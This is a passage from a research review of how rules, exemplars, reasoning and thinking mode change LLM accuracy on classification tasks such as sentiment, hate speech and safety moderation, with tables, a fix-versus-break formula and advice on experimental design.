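On question type, exemplars and reasoning each lowered Qwen3-8B's score when used alone but raised it by 4 points when combined. Perhaps the exemplars showed what the six category names meant, and the model could use those meanings when reasoning. On irony, GPT-5.2 also gained more from the two together than from either alone. So, at least for a small model, testing reasoning in a bare prompt can wrongly suggest that it would hurt in a prompt with exemplars. On film reviews, the combination made little difference for either model.

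### What longer reasoning costs

The other five prompting methods use more text. One samples several chains of reasoning and takes a majority vote, and another asks for a single, much longer chain. A third collects separate clues and combines the answers they suggest. The last two explore alternative lines of thought, one as a branching tree and the other as a network. The table shows GPT-5.2's average number of tokens per run and its average macro-F1 over the five datasets.

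| Prompting method | Tokens per run | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 82,000 | 87.3 |
| Step by step | 170,000 | 87.1 |
| One long chain | 299,000 | 89.0 |
| Several chains and a vote | 1,058,000 | 87.7 |
| Branching tree | 1,405,000 | 88.0 |
| Network | 1,467,000 | 88.7 |

Doubling the tokens did not raise the score here. The long chain used 3.7 times as many tokens and raised it by 1.7 points, mostly on sarcasm. The tree used 17 times as many tokens as a direct answer and raised the score by 0.7 points. It lowered the other eight models' scores on film reviews by 2 to 11 points. Qwen3-8B gained much more. Voting raised its average score from 65.8 to 78.0 with eight times as many tokens as a direct answer, and one long chain raised it to 78.3.

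### Thinking mode in four sizes of Qwen3

None of those comparisons isolates model size, because the models come from different families or were trained differently. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) provides a better test by comparing four sizes of Qwen3, each with thinking mode on and off. In both modes the prompt asks for a label and then a brief explanation, so the only difference is the reasoning before the label. The table gives F1 without and with thinking, for prompts without exemplars.

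| Parameters | Film reviews (2 labels) | Product reviews (5 labels) | Emotions (27 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 97.0 → 97.5 | 75.9 → 69.9 | 37.5 → 38.7 |
| 8 billion | 98.2 → 97.7 | 71.1 → 77.9 | 35.8 → 38.4 |
| 14 billion | 96.5 → 98.2 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 36.1 → 42.6 |
| 32 billion | 98.2 → 98.6 | 75.7 → 74.9 | 34.7 → 41.6 |

On the emotion task, the gain from thinking grew with each increase in model size, from about 1 point to 7. Without thinking, the larger models were no better than the smallest one, so any advantage from size appeared only when they reasoned first. The pattern was similar when each condition used its best number of exemplars, with gains of 0.6, 3.1, 6.6 and 6.2 points. Thinking made the models six to eight times slower on this task.

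The other two columns show no such trend. Performance on film reviews had almost no room to improve. On product reviews, performance fell for the smallest and largest models and rose for the middle two.

Huang and Wang argue that reasoning harms simple tasks and helps complex ones. Their most striking figure for harm is a 19.9-point loss on film reviews, but it comes from comparing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. The two differ in training as well as in reasoning. Both scored 99.3 when given exemplars, so the bare prompt or the answer format is a more likely cause of the loss than an inability to judge film reviews. When Huang and Wang switched thinking on and off within one model, thinking helped on film reviews in 9 of 14 comparisons.

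They also read the models' outputs and found a plausible explanation for how reasoning can cause errors. While reasoning about a clearly favourable review, a model may mention a minor complaint, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally choose the wrong label as a result. For emotions, weighing such details helps to separate "disappointment" from "sadness". That explanation is reasonable, but the number of labels is a poor measure of complexity. Irony has two labels and produced some of the largest changes in Guo and colleagues' experiment, while reasoning worsened small models' performance on question type, which has six.

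### False alarms and missed cases

Reasoning is commonly thought to help models detect hate that a text only implies. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, gives the example "He's one of those people", where a model may need to spell out who "those people" are to detect the insult. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) reports that, for hate speech in Portuguese, the best prompts asked for both the label and the moral value at stake, such as harm or fairness. Those prompts specify the kind of reason to give, unlike a general request to think.

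*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on a related task, in which models labelled requests to chatbots, and chatbots' responses, as safe or unsafe. "Unsafe" covered toxic language and other content, such as help with crimes, but the prompt didn't define it. In the reasoning condition, the model wrote its reasons before the label, and the prompt included two short sample reasons.

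Besides accuracy, Chegini and colleagues measured how many unsafe texts a model catches when it may flag only 1% of the safe ones. They used the probability the model assigned to "unsafe" as a score and raised the cut-off until the model flagged only 1% of safe texts. A platform that handles millions of harmless messages needs such a limit. The table gives averages over nine datasets, without and with reasoning.

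| Model | Accuracy | Unsafe texts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5 → 65.8 | 21.7 → 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 → 77.7 | 31.8 → 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6 → 78.9 | 33.5 → 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4 → 81.9 | 32.6 → 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 |

The effect of reasoning on accuracy varies with model size differently in the two families. In the Llama models, reasoning raised accuracy substantially at the smaller size and lowered it slightly at the larger, though the smaller model was barely above chance without reasoning. In the Qwen models, the gain was larger at 14 and 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Under the strict limit on false alarms, reasoning lowered the result for all five models.

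Without reasoning, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of these false alarms and caused 63 new ones, a net reduction of 642. Chegini and colleagues offer this as an illustration of how reasoning raises accuracy, but the same model's average accuracy fell. If the counts cover the same texts as the average, reasoning must have made the model miss more than 642 additional unsafe texts. Reasoning made the model more lenient, which would help on a dataset with many safe texts and hurt on one with many unsafe texts. This may be why its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.3% on OpenAI's moderation data and fell from 80.4% to 73.5% on BeaverTails.

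Reasoning hurts under the strict limit because it makes models more certain, including when they are wrong. Without reasoning, many wrong answers have middling probabilities, so a higher cut-off removes them. After reasoning, most probabilities lie close to 0 or 1, so a higher cut-off can't separate mistaken "unsafe" answers from correct ones. The effect was strongest in a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for this task, which caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

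A rule in the prompt to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain reduced the problem. With this rule, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, caught 40.1% of toxic messages on one dataset at the 1% limit, up from 21.5%. Such rules generally had smaller effects or none without reasoning. Averaging the scores obtained with and without reasoning also helped, though it requires running the model twice. For Qwen2.5-14B, the averaged scores gave an accuracy of 81.8% and caught 33.9% of unsafe texts, close to or above the better mode on each measure.

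### Reasons supplied with the examples

The first results from adding explanations to exemplars were modest. *FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023) cites a systematic evaluation by Lampinen and colleagues (2022) that found only a marginal improvement, even in a model with 280 billion parameters. Short explanations did somewhat better in Si and colleagues' experiment with ambiguous exemplars, at least for text-davinci-002.

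Zhou and colleagues studied inference, a task related to paraphrase. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They used two datasets, e-SNLI, with explanations written by people, and e-HANS, which has only two labels and explanations that follow fixed templates. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-3, with about 1.3 and 175 billion parameters, on 16 examples per label, with and without explanations. They then had GPT-3 write one explanation for each possible label, and a separate classifier based on the small model RoBERTa read these explanations and chose the label. The table gives accuracy.

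| System | e-SNLI, smaller GPT-3 | e-SNLI, larger GPT-3 | e-HANS, smaller GPT-3 | e-HANS, larger GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without explanations | 56.0 | 78.6 | 60.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-3, explanation before the label | 33.6 | 50.6 | 63.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-3, explanation after the label | 60.3 | 70.1 | 60.4 | 55.7 |
| Separate classifier that reads the explanations | 77.9 | 84.3 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

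Fine-tuning the larger GPT-3 model to give explanations lowered its accuracy in all four comparisons, once by 28 points. The smaller model's accuracy rose in two, fell sharply in one and stayed level in the other. Both models are long obsolete, and results from fine-tuning don't carry over directly to prompts. But these results are evidence against the idea that explanations only start to help once a model is large enough.

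The separate classifier did better than GPT-3, but it scored 78.3 on e-SNLI and 70.7 on e-HANS even without explanations. Adding explanations from the larger GPT-3 raised those scores by 6.0 and 1.2 points, while adding explanations from the smaller one lowered them by 0.4 and 6.6. The system with explanations also had the advantage of averaging two classifiers. On e-HANS, a later version of the larger GPT-3 reached 85.7 with ordinary exemplars in the prompt and no explanations.

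When the classifier received human explanations for the test cases, its accuracy rose to 94.5% on e-SNLI and 100% on e-HANS. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that good explanations contain a lot of information. But an explanation written to support the correct label can reveal the label, and in e-HANS the explanation for a "neutral" case always contains the words "not know". A user classifying new texts would not have such explanations.

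Later work has mostly supplied reasons in training rather than in the prompt. The survey on abuse detection describes HateCOT, a collection of more than 52,000 abusive and harmless texts with detailed explanations. According to the survey, models trained on it generalise better to kinds of abuse that are not in their training data.

### Whether the stated reason produces the label

Zhou and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that a model's good explanation for a label is what led it to that label. They rated a sample of the larger GPT-3's explanations on whether they logically supported the correct answer. On e-SNLI, 45% of the explanations written for the correct label logically supported it, compared with only 15% of those written for a wrong label. These explanations still raised the classifier's accuracy by 6 points.

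They suspected that the classifier was reacting to phrases typical of each label, such as "not know". To test this, they replaced nouns and certain verbs at random, so that "The man is smiling, not frowning" might become "The sailor is creating, not working". This kept the sentence's form but made its content irrelevant to the case. The classifier changed its answer in 4.5% of cases on e-SNLI and in none on e-HANS, so the explanations affected the label largely through their wording rather than their argument.

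Chegini and colleagues also found that written reasoning can affect a label. They cut a model's reasoning off after each token and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, the probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. The reasoning text evidently moved the model to a wrong answer it would not have given at once. The probability rose steadily in the same way across many false alarms. This establishes that the text matters, but the experiment did not scramble the content as Zhou and colleagues did, so it does not establish that the particular reasons caused the change.

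A reason given after the label can't have caused it, but may still identify what the label was based on. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) tested this with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. After a model had classified a text correctly, the researchers asked it to pick out the words that justified the label, and compared its choice with words human annotators had picked. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical choices. Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English film reviews, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 on news articles about forced labour, depending on the indicator of forced labour.

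The researchers then masked the chosen words and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell. Masking the models' choices lowered it at least as much as masking the humans' choices, especially for the first few words, so the models' choices did matter to the label. However, the researchers masked the words in order of their measured effect, which makes a steep early drop likely, and the drop was less pronounced in random order. For film reviews and news articles, they also asked for reasons only when the label was correct, so the result doesn't show whether a model's reasons for its mistakes, which someone repairing a prompt would want to rely on, are equally accurate.

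In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) examined reasons for mistakes using 421 HateCheck sentence patterns, each with seven versions that differ only in the group they mention. Four models that were current in September 2026 labelled each version and gave a reason. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

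The reasons changed along with the labels. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" not hateful, on the grounds that it expressed personal dislike of an individual and lacked dehumanisation or calls for violence. It labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful because it expressed aversion to them as a group. Hy4 missed the version about women but caught at least one other version in 30 patterns, and its reasons showed this contrast in 22 of them. The criterion it gave for women can't be the one it applies in general, since the sentence about trans people is no more dehumanising. Each reason looks acceptable alone, so the inconsistency only appears when the two are compared.

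Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. The gap for women shrank to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant, and the models gave the same kind of reason as before for most of the remaining errors. The definition had a clear effect on statements about immigrants. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 now missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught earlier, giving as its reason that the definition didn't list immigrants. There is good evidence that the stated reason was close to the real one in those 13 cases, because the label changed when the researchers added the definition that the reason refers to.

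## Why the same prompt can help a weak model and hurt a strong one

On sentiment tasks, rules helped the weaker Flan-T5 models and hurt ChatGPT. On paraphrase tasks, correct exemplars raised the accuracy of the smallest Gemma 3 model and lowered that of the largest. Simple arithmetic can produce such reversals even if every model responds to prompts identically, so they don't prove that strong models respond differently.

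### Fixed and broken predictions

A prompt component fixes some of a model's errors and breaks some of its correct answers. Suppose that without the component a model is right on a share *a* of the texts, and that the component fixes a share *r* of its errors and breaks a share *b* of its correct answers. Accuracy then changes by

change = (1 − a) × r − a × b

Take r = 0.20 and b = 0.05. A model with 60% accuracy makes 40 errors per 100 texts. The component fixes 8 of them and breaks 3 of the 60 correct answers, for a gain of 5 points. A model with 95% accuracy makes only 5 errors, of which the component fixes 1, while it breaks 4.75 of the 95 correct answers. That model loses 3.75 points. Setting the change to zero gives the accuracy at which the component makes no difference:

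a = r / (r + b) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%

The more accurate a model already is, the fewer wrong answers a prompt can correct and the more right answers it can break. To break even at 60% accuracy, the share of wrong answers it corrects (r) must be 1.5 times the share of right answers it breaks (b). The required ratio rises to 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A prompt that helps a weak model and hurts a strong one is therefore not, on its own, evidence that larger models treat rules differently.

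We can estimate r and b for a real classifier, CoPE, from the counts that Paschalides and colleagues published. On HateCheck, adding the definition fixed 0.8% of CoPE's predictions and broke 2.5%. Judging by its macro-F1, CoPE was right on about 96% of the texts without the definition, so the definition fixed roughly 20% of its errors (r) and broke about 2.6% of its correct predictions (b). The break-even accuracy is then about 88%. With the same rates, a model that was 75% accurate would have gained 3 points from the definition, whereas CoPE lost almost 2.

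However, the rates vary between models. Laya and Bespoke-Nimble scored far below CoPE on HateCheck and still lost points when given the definition, while Decider gained. The arithmetic shows how a reversal can happen, but we can't predict one without knowing why r and b differ.

### Explanations and their predictions

| Possible explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The component repairs unusable answers, or a habit of giving one label | Large gains only in models with that fault, and little gain once the fault is gone |
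| The rules repeat what a strong model already does | Few fixes in strong models, but gains from rules that add information |
| The supplied definition conflicts with the learned one | Larger losses in larger models, but only where the two meanings differ |
| Small models ignore rules and large ones over-apply them | Larger models change more answers, and their new errors come from reading a rule too literally |
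| The labels follow a different standard from the rules | The loss disappears when annotators relabel the texts under the rules in the prompt |
| A long list of rules dilutes attention | Losses grow with the list and are worst in weak models |
| Training matters more than size | Models of equal size differ as much as models of very different sizes |

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and they affect different parts of the formula. Format repair raises r in weak models, redundant rules lower r in strong ones, and over-application raises b.

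### Repairs and one-sided answers

There is good evidence that a prompt can help a model by correcting the format of its answers. This probably explains much of Mistral 7B's large gain from exemplars on Ukrainian news. A model that already answers in the right format can't gain anything this way.

The effect of detailed rules, like that of splitting a definition into questions, depends on which way a model errs as well as on how often. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models that process both text and images, using posts from the social network Bluesky. With only sparse descriptions of the labels, the models flagged too many posts. On a random sample of posts, detailed rules reduced flagging in every model and brought it closer to the rate of human annotators.

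### Rules that repeat what the model already does

A rule that gives a model no new information can't fix much, but it can still break correct answers. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They took problems that a model had solved and turned features of each solution, such as its word count or method, into five explicit constraints. They then gave the model the same problems with those constraints added. Its original solutions had shown that it could meet all the constraints and solve the problems.

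The share of problems it now got wrong is b in the formula. The table gives this share for five sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Parameters | Maths | Questions that need several facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 34.7% | 34.4% | 38.4% |
| 7 billion | 13.5% | 41.6% | 48.8% |
| 14 billion | 9.7% | 29.4% | 57.2% |
| 32 billion | 7.2% | 23.6% | 44.1% |
| 72 billion | 9.1% | 19.9% | 35.8% |

Redundant constraints broke many correct answers. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust model in the study, lost 3% of its correct answers in maths and 15% in question answering. But b, the share of correct answers broken, mostly fell with model size in those two tasks. In code, it rose up to 14 billion parameters and then fell. This is evidence against the idea that instructions generally disturb larger models more easily. A lower b also raises the baseline accuracy above which a prompt does more harm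 than good. If the prompt fixes 20% of wrong answers (r = 0.20), lowering b from 0.05 to 0.02 raises that threshold from 80% to 91%.

None of the study's tasks is text classification, and the study has two other limits. First, it counts only the correct answers that became wrong. Qi and colleagues left out the problems that a model had first got wrong, some of which the constraints might have fixed. Second, any rewording makes some correct answers wrong. When the researchers lengthened the maths problems by paraphrasing them, without adding constraints, six models lost between 2.1% and 7.4% of their correct answers. With the constraints, the same models lost between 8.7% and 13.5%. For most of these models, the loss from paraphrasing was about half as large as the loss from the constraints, or more, although Qi and colleagues call it negligible.

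Rules that add information can help a strong model more than a weak one. On the two political-science codebooks that helped, Llama-3.3-70B gained more than Mistral-7B. This fits fairly well with the prediction that a rule's effect depends on whether it is redundant for a particular model, and that more rules are redundant for a strong model.

### Definitions that conflict with learned ones

Larger models might be more likely to keep using the meanings they learned in training when a prompt gives different ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports a test in which the prompt redefined π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. The smallest model in every family did better than chance, but in more than half of the families the largest model was at or below chance. The two largest models tested, Chinchilla and PaLM, date from 2022.

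Later results suggest the opposite. When the labels in the exemplars were flipped, larger versions of PaLM followed the new meanings more than small ones did. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) gave a model a prompt that defined "letter" as mouse and had it complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, and that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%.

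That experiment doesn't compare model sizes, and its redefinition is hard to miss. A definition of hate speech that differs in only one clause from the one the model learned would be a harder test. Still, there is little reason to expect today's larger models to be worse at adopting a meaning given in the prompt.

### The Prompting Inversion

The idea that rules hurt strong models because those models over-apply them is now associated with one experiment. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested three OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems rather than a text classification task. The first prompt contained only the problem, and the second added a request to think step by step. The third told the model that it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and gave it four rules: use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, use no outside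 common sense, show every step, and put the result after the words "Final Answer:". The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.00 |
| Step by step | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.36 |
| Rules | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.00 |

Khan calls the change between GPT-4o and GPT-5 the "Prompting Inversion" and describes it as guardrails turning into handcuffs. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. GPT-5 took this to mean two years old when given the step-by-step prompt, but read the phrase literally and answered three when given the rules.

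The rules hurt GPT-5 only in comparison with the step-by-step prompt. GPT-5 scored 94.00% both with the rules and with the bare problem, but it made 79 errors with the rules and 48 with the step-by-step prompt. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01 however much the two sets of errors overlap). The benefit for GPT-4o is less certain. It solved four more problems with the rules than with the step-by-step prompt, and even if the rules caused no errors on problems the step-by-step prompt got right, an exact McNemar test gives p = 0.125.

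Khan's error classification also provides little evidence that GPT-5 over-applied the rules more than GPT-4o did. Among 100 problems, excessive literalness or rigidity caused two errors in GPT-4o and three in GPT-5. The number of errors that the rules could fix changed more. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o made five errors by misreading the problem or bringing in irrelevant knowledge, and GPT-5 made none.

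Using the same rates for every model can reproduce most of the pattern. If the rules fix 80% of the errors a model makes on the bare problem and break 5% of its correct answers, the formula predicts gains of 6.9, 5.2 and 0.1 points for models that start at 86%, 88% and 94% accuracy. The observed gains were 7, 9 and 0. Fitting two rates to three results proves little, but it shows that a special mechanism isn't needed to explain most of the pattern.

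Khan also ran each prompt only once, which is another reason for caution. The program that read the answers looked first for "Final Answer:", which only the rule prompt asked for, and could otherwise fall back on the last number in the response. Part of the rules' advantage in the weaker models may therefore come from better parsing. Some of the illustrative cases are also faulty. In one, Khan counts a response to the step-by-step prompt as a failure, although it reaches the correct answer of 540 metres. In another, Khan marks 17 as the wrong continuation of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, although 17 fits the sequence and the pattern stated in the problem doesn't. Khan also identifies the GPT-5 model as a preview version dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced the results.

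Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with other model families or on a classification task. The closest classification result is ChatGPT's loss on sentiment, and the missing "neutral" label may explain much of that loss.

### Labels that follow another standard

When a prompt's rules disagree with some of the labels, they limit the accuracy a model can reach by following them. If the rules and labels agree on 90% of the texts, a model that applies the rules perfectly scores 90%. A weak model that scored 60% without the rules would gain 30 points, while a strong one that scored 95% would lose 5.

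ChatGPT's "neutral" answers to film reviews fit this explanation, as do most of CoPE's losses when it received a definition. But HateCheck's labels closely follow its own definition, so a mismatch of standards can't easily explain CoPE's loss on HateCheck. Part of the harm must come from something else, perhaps the wording of the definition.

### How many instructions a model can follow

Luz de Araujo and Roth's prompts contained up to 53 rules, which may have been too many for 2023 models. Tests of how many instructions a model can follow have produced very different results, mostly because they measure different things.

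*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. With all 500, the best model included 68% of them. This result is out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), by Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reproduced the earlier results for three of the original models and then tested newer ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750, and GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000.

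Other recent tests give much lower limits. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, 10 to 160 rules on matters such as word counts, required words and exact openings. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that met them all, whatever the format of the list. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined up to 12 harder constraints, such as avoiding a letter throughout a text. Once there were seven constraints, GPT-5.5 met them all less than half the time, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer.

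These findings are compatible. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still misses 50. If a model meets each of 80 rules 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all 80 in fewer than 2% of responses. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) instead attributes much of the decline to tension and conflict between instructions. The two studies don't necessarily disagree, because Vasileva's procedure screened out incompatible constraints, rejecting about 98% of the combinations at 12 constraints. Classification rules aren't screened this way, and those on the sentiment list did interfere with one another.

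Classification also differs from these tasks in how many instructions apply. A report has to satisfy every instruction at once, while a text to be classified usually falls under one or two rules, and the model has to find those and disregard the rest. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested up to ten instructions but acknowledges that it covers no conditional ones.

Closer evidence comes from *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), which gave GPT-4o mini lists of rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a rule matters only where its word occurs. The model could follow about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing. The models Luz de Araujo and Roth used are older than GPT-4o mini, so 53 rules may well have exceeded what some of them could apply reliably.

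*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests how the length of a rule list affects classification itself. The decision model Jev judged whether posts broke the rules of large online communities, and which rule they broke. Its score is the average of its results on violating and compliant posts, so always answering "no rules broken" would score 50. Jev scored 53.6 with all of a community's rules in the prompt and 58.2 with only the rules that a search had selected as relevant.

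The gain came entirely from compliant posts, where Jev's result rose from 63.2 to 87.6. On violating posts, it fell from 43.9 to 28.7. The shorter list made Jev more lenient, perhaps because the search sometimes missed the relevant rule. The higher average therefore isn't clear evidence of better attention to the rules.

Dilution is also a poor explanation for losses in strong models, since they can handle longer lists than weak ones. Qi and colleagues found something closer to the opposite in maths, where seven models gave more attention to the constraints when they failed than when they succeeded, especially towards the end of the response. The constraints may have drawn attention away from the problem, or the models may have returned to the constraints because they had already gone wrong. Kutomanov cites an extreme case of instructions interfering with a task, a 2026 study by Mittal in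 which requirements about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 93% to 27%.

### Size or training

Models of equal size can differ greatly in how many correct answers they keep when extra instructions are added. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, GLM-Z1 kept 65% on average and Qwen3 kept 81%, though both have 32 billion parameters. This 16-point difference is slightly larger than the 14-point difference between the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, which kept 64% and 78%.

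The training method also seems to matter. Qi and colleagues compared models built on Qwen2.5 and found that those trained on maths by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, tended to keep more of their correct maths answers under constraints than those trained to imitate long written solutions. The researchers call these observations preliminary.

Training can also make a model better at using rules without any increase in size. After extra training on policies, both of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models slightly outscored gpt-5-thinking at applying several policies at once. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5, or Flan-T5 with ChatGPT, therefore doesn't isolate any effect of size, because the models' training also differs.

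### A rise followed by a fall

The discussion so far applies only to models that can use the component, since other models can't benefit from it. The smaller Flan-T5 models never wrote the reasons they were prompted to give, and in a pilot study the guideline for marking diseases helped Gemma-3-27B but not Gemma-3-12B. On emotion labels, the benefit of Qwen3's thinking mode grew with each increase in model size. In these cases, more capability made the component more useful, which is the reverse of the pattern in the formula.

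Together, the two effects produce a rise followed by a fall. Suppose again that r = 0.20 and b = 0.05 whenever a model uses the component, but that weaker models use it on only some of the texts. The figures in this table are invented.

| Accuracy without the component | Share of texts on which the model uses it | Change if the model always used it | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | +7.5 | +0.75 |
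| 60% | 60% | +5.0 | +3.0 |
| 70% | 90% | +2.5 | +2.25 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 95% | 100% | −3.75 | −3.75 |

A rule, exemplar or rationale tends to help most when the model is neither the weakest nor the strongest. The weakest model has the most to gain but hardly uses the added component, while the strongest uses it fully but has few errors left to fix. The point where the benefit peaks depends on the task as well as the model. A component that conveys an arbitrary convention may keep helping very capable models, because they still make the errors it fixes.

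Real curves may also start below zero. Rules lowered the average score of the three smallest Flan-T5 models by up to two points, so a rule that a model can't apply well may still make it get answers wrong that it would otherwise get right.

No experiment has traced the whole curve for one component on one classification task. Flan-T5's results on hate speech resemble the rising part, and Gemma 3's results on paraphrase resemble the falling part. Khan's three models seem to show both parts, but the rise from the first model to the second is a difference of only two maths problems.

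## How to measure the effect of a prompt component and its change with scale

Most of the effects in these experiments are a few percentage points, and changing the prompt's wording, length or answer format can easily produce a difference of that size. Researchers have to rule out these causes before they can attribute an effect to rules, exemplars or rationales. They also have to test directly whether the effect differs between model sizes, which few studies do.

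### Crossing the components

Rules, exemplars and a request for reasons can each be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts. Researchers who test all eight can measure the effect of each component four times, once for each combination of the other two. Luz de Araujo and Roth tested six of the eight, so they could measure the effect of a request for reasons only in prompts that contained rules.

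The extra prompts matter because one component can change the effect of another. In the same experiment, exemplars raised Zephyr's score on the Founta tweets by 3.6 points when the prompt had no rules and lowered it by 2.2 points when it did. The average of the two effects, +0.7 points, is not an accurate estimate of the effect in either case.

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, ran a much larger crossed experiment. They tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning, on 600 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence follows from the other. They crossed model size with factors such as the number of exemplars, the balance of their labels and the wording of the instruction, which gave 1,536 set-ups. They estimated the average effect of each factor by regression, then used an analysis of variance to test whether pairs and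 triplets of factors interacted. The wording of the instruction for the test case had by far the largest effect, and that effect also depended most on the rest of the set-up. The models are old, but the experiment crossed size with the other factors, which is necessary to support a claim about scale.

The models should come from one family, and three sizes are too few to establish a trend. If size made no difference and every ordering of the measured effects were equally likely, the effect would rise steadily across three sizes one time in six, and fall steadily equally often. Across five sizes, each pattern would occur one time in 120.

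*In-Context Probing* (Amini and Ciaramita, 2023) tested all five sizes of Flan-T5, with five wordings of each instruction and five random draws of exemplars. The tasks included recognising paraphrased medical questions and detecting hate speech in tweets. On the tweets, rewording the instruction changed the scores considerably for every model except the smallest, which scored poorly whatever the wording. Its stable results were therefore probably not a sign of robustness. Results from a model that performs no better than chance can't show whether a component helps, so a study should report them separately.

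The five sizes of Flan-T5 were all trained the same way, so repeating the experiment on a second model family would show whether the trend depends on that training.

### Controls for length and for the mere presence of rules

Adding rules changes at least three things: the prompt gets longer, it contains a list of instructions, and those instructions carry information about the task. Two control prompts can help separate their effects. One replaces the rules with random text of the same length, and the other with an equally long list of irrelevant rules. The accuracies in this table are invented.

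| Prompt | Accuracy | Change from the row above | Likely source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | | |
| With random text | 77 | −3 | Length |
| With irrelevant rules | 79 | +2 | The presence of readable instructions |
| With the real rules | 82 | +3 | What the rules say |

Comparing only the first and last rows would show a gain of 2 points. It would miss that the content of the rules added 3 points and that the longer prompt lowered the score, a loss that a shorter list might avoid. Random text doesn't isolate the effect of length perfectly, because it is also strange to read. Ovcharov used such a control for exemplars, but only to measure changes inside the models, so the control's effect on accuracy is still unknown.

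The irrelevant rules should push the model towards the same label as the real ones. Many of Luz de Araujo and Roth's rules for question pairs describe changes that leave the meaning the same. A good control list would contain as many such rules, but about changes that never occur in the test, such as "The font does not affect a question's meaning". If this list also makes the model answer "same" more often, part of the apparent benefit of the real rules is a shift towards one label. Reporting how often the model gives each label under each prompt shows such shifts.

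Rationales need a different control, because a model that explains its answer first also writes more before answering. Asking the model to paraphrase the text being classified before it answers would show how much of the effect comes from the extra writing rather than from giving reasons.

### Several wordings and several sets of exemplars

Trivial features of a prompt can change scores more than most of the components studied in this literature. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting, such as capital letters, separators and option numbering. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points.

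Changing the format could reverse a comparison between model sizes. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B was ahead by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14% chance that it would trail by at least 2 points with another. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 texts. A significance test on one prompt accounts for the choice of texts but not the choice of format.

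Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found in *State of What Art?* that changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered Flan-T5-Large's performance by 28% on average and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46%. The average effect of rules changed sign between the same two models in Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiment. Mizrahi and colleagues scored each wording on only 100 texts, so some of the variation is sampling noise, but a study that used one wording could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of model size.

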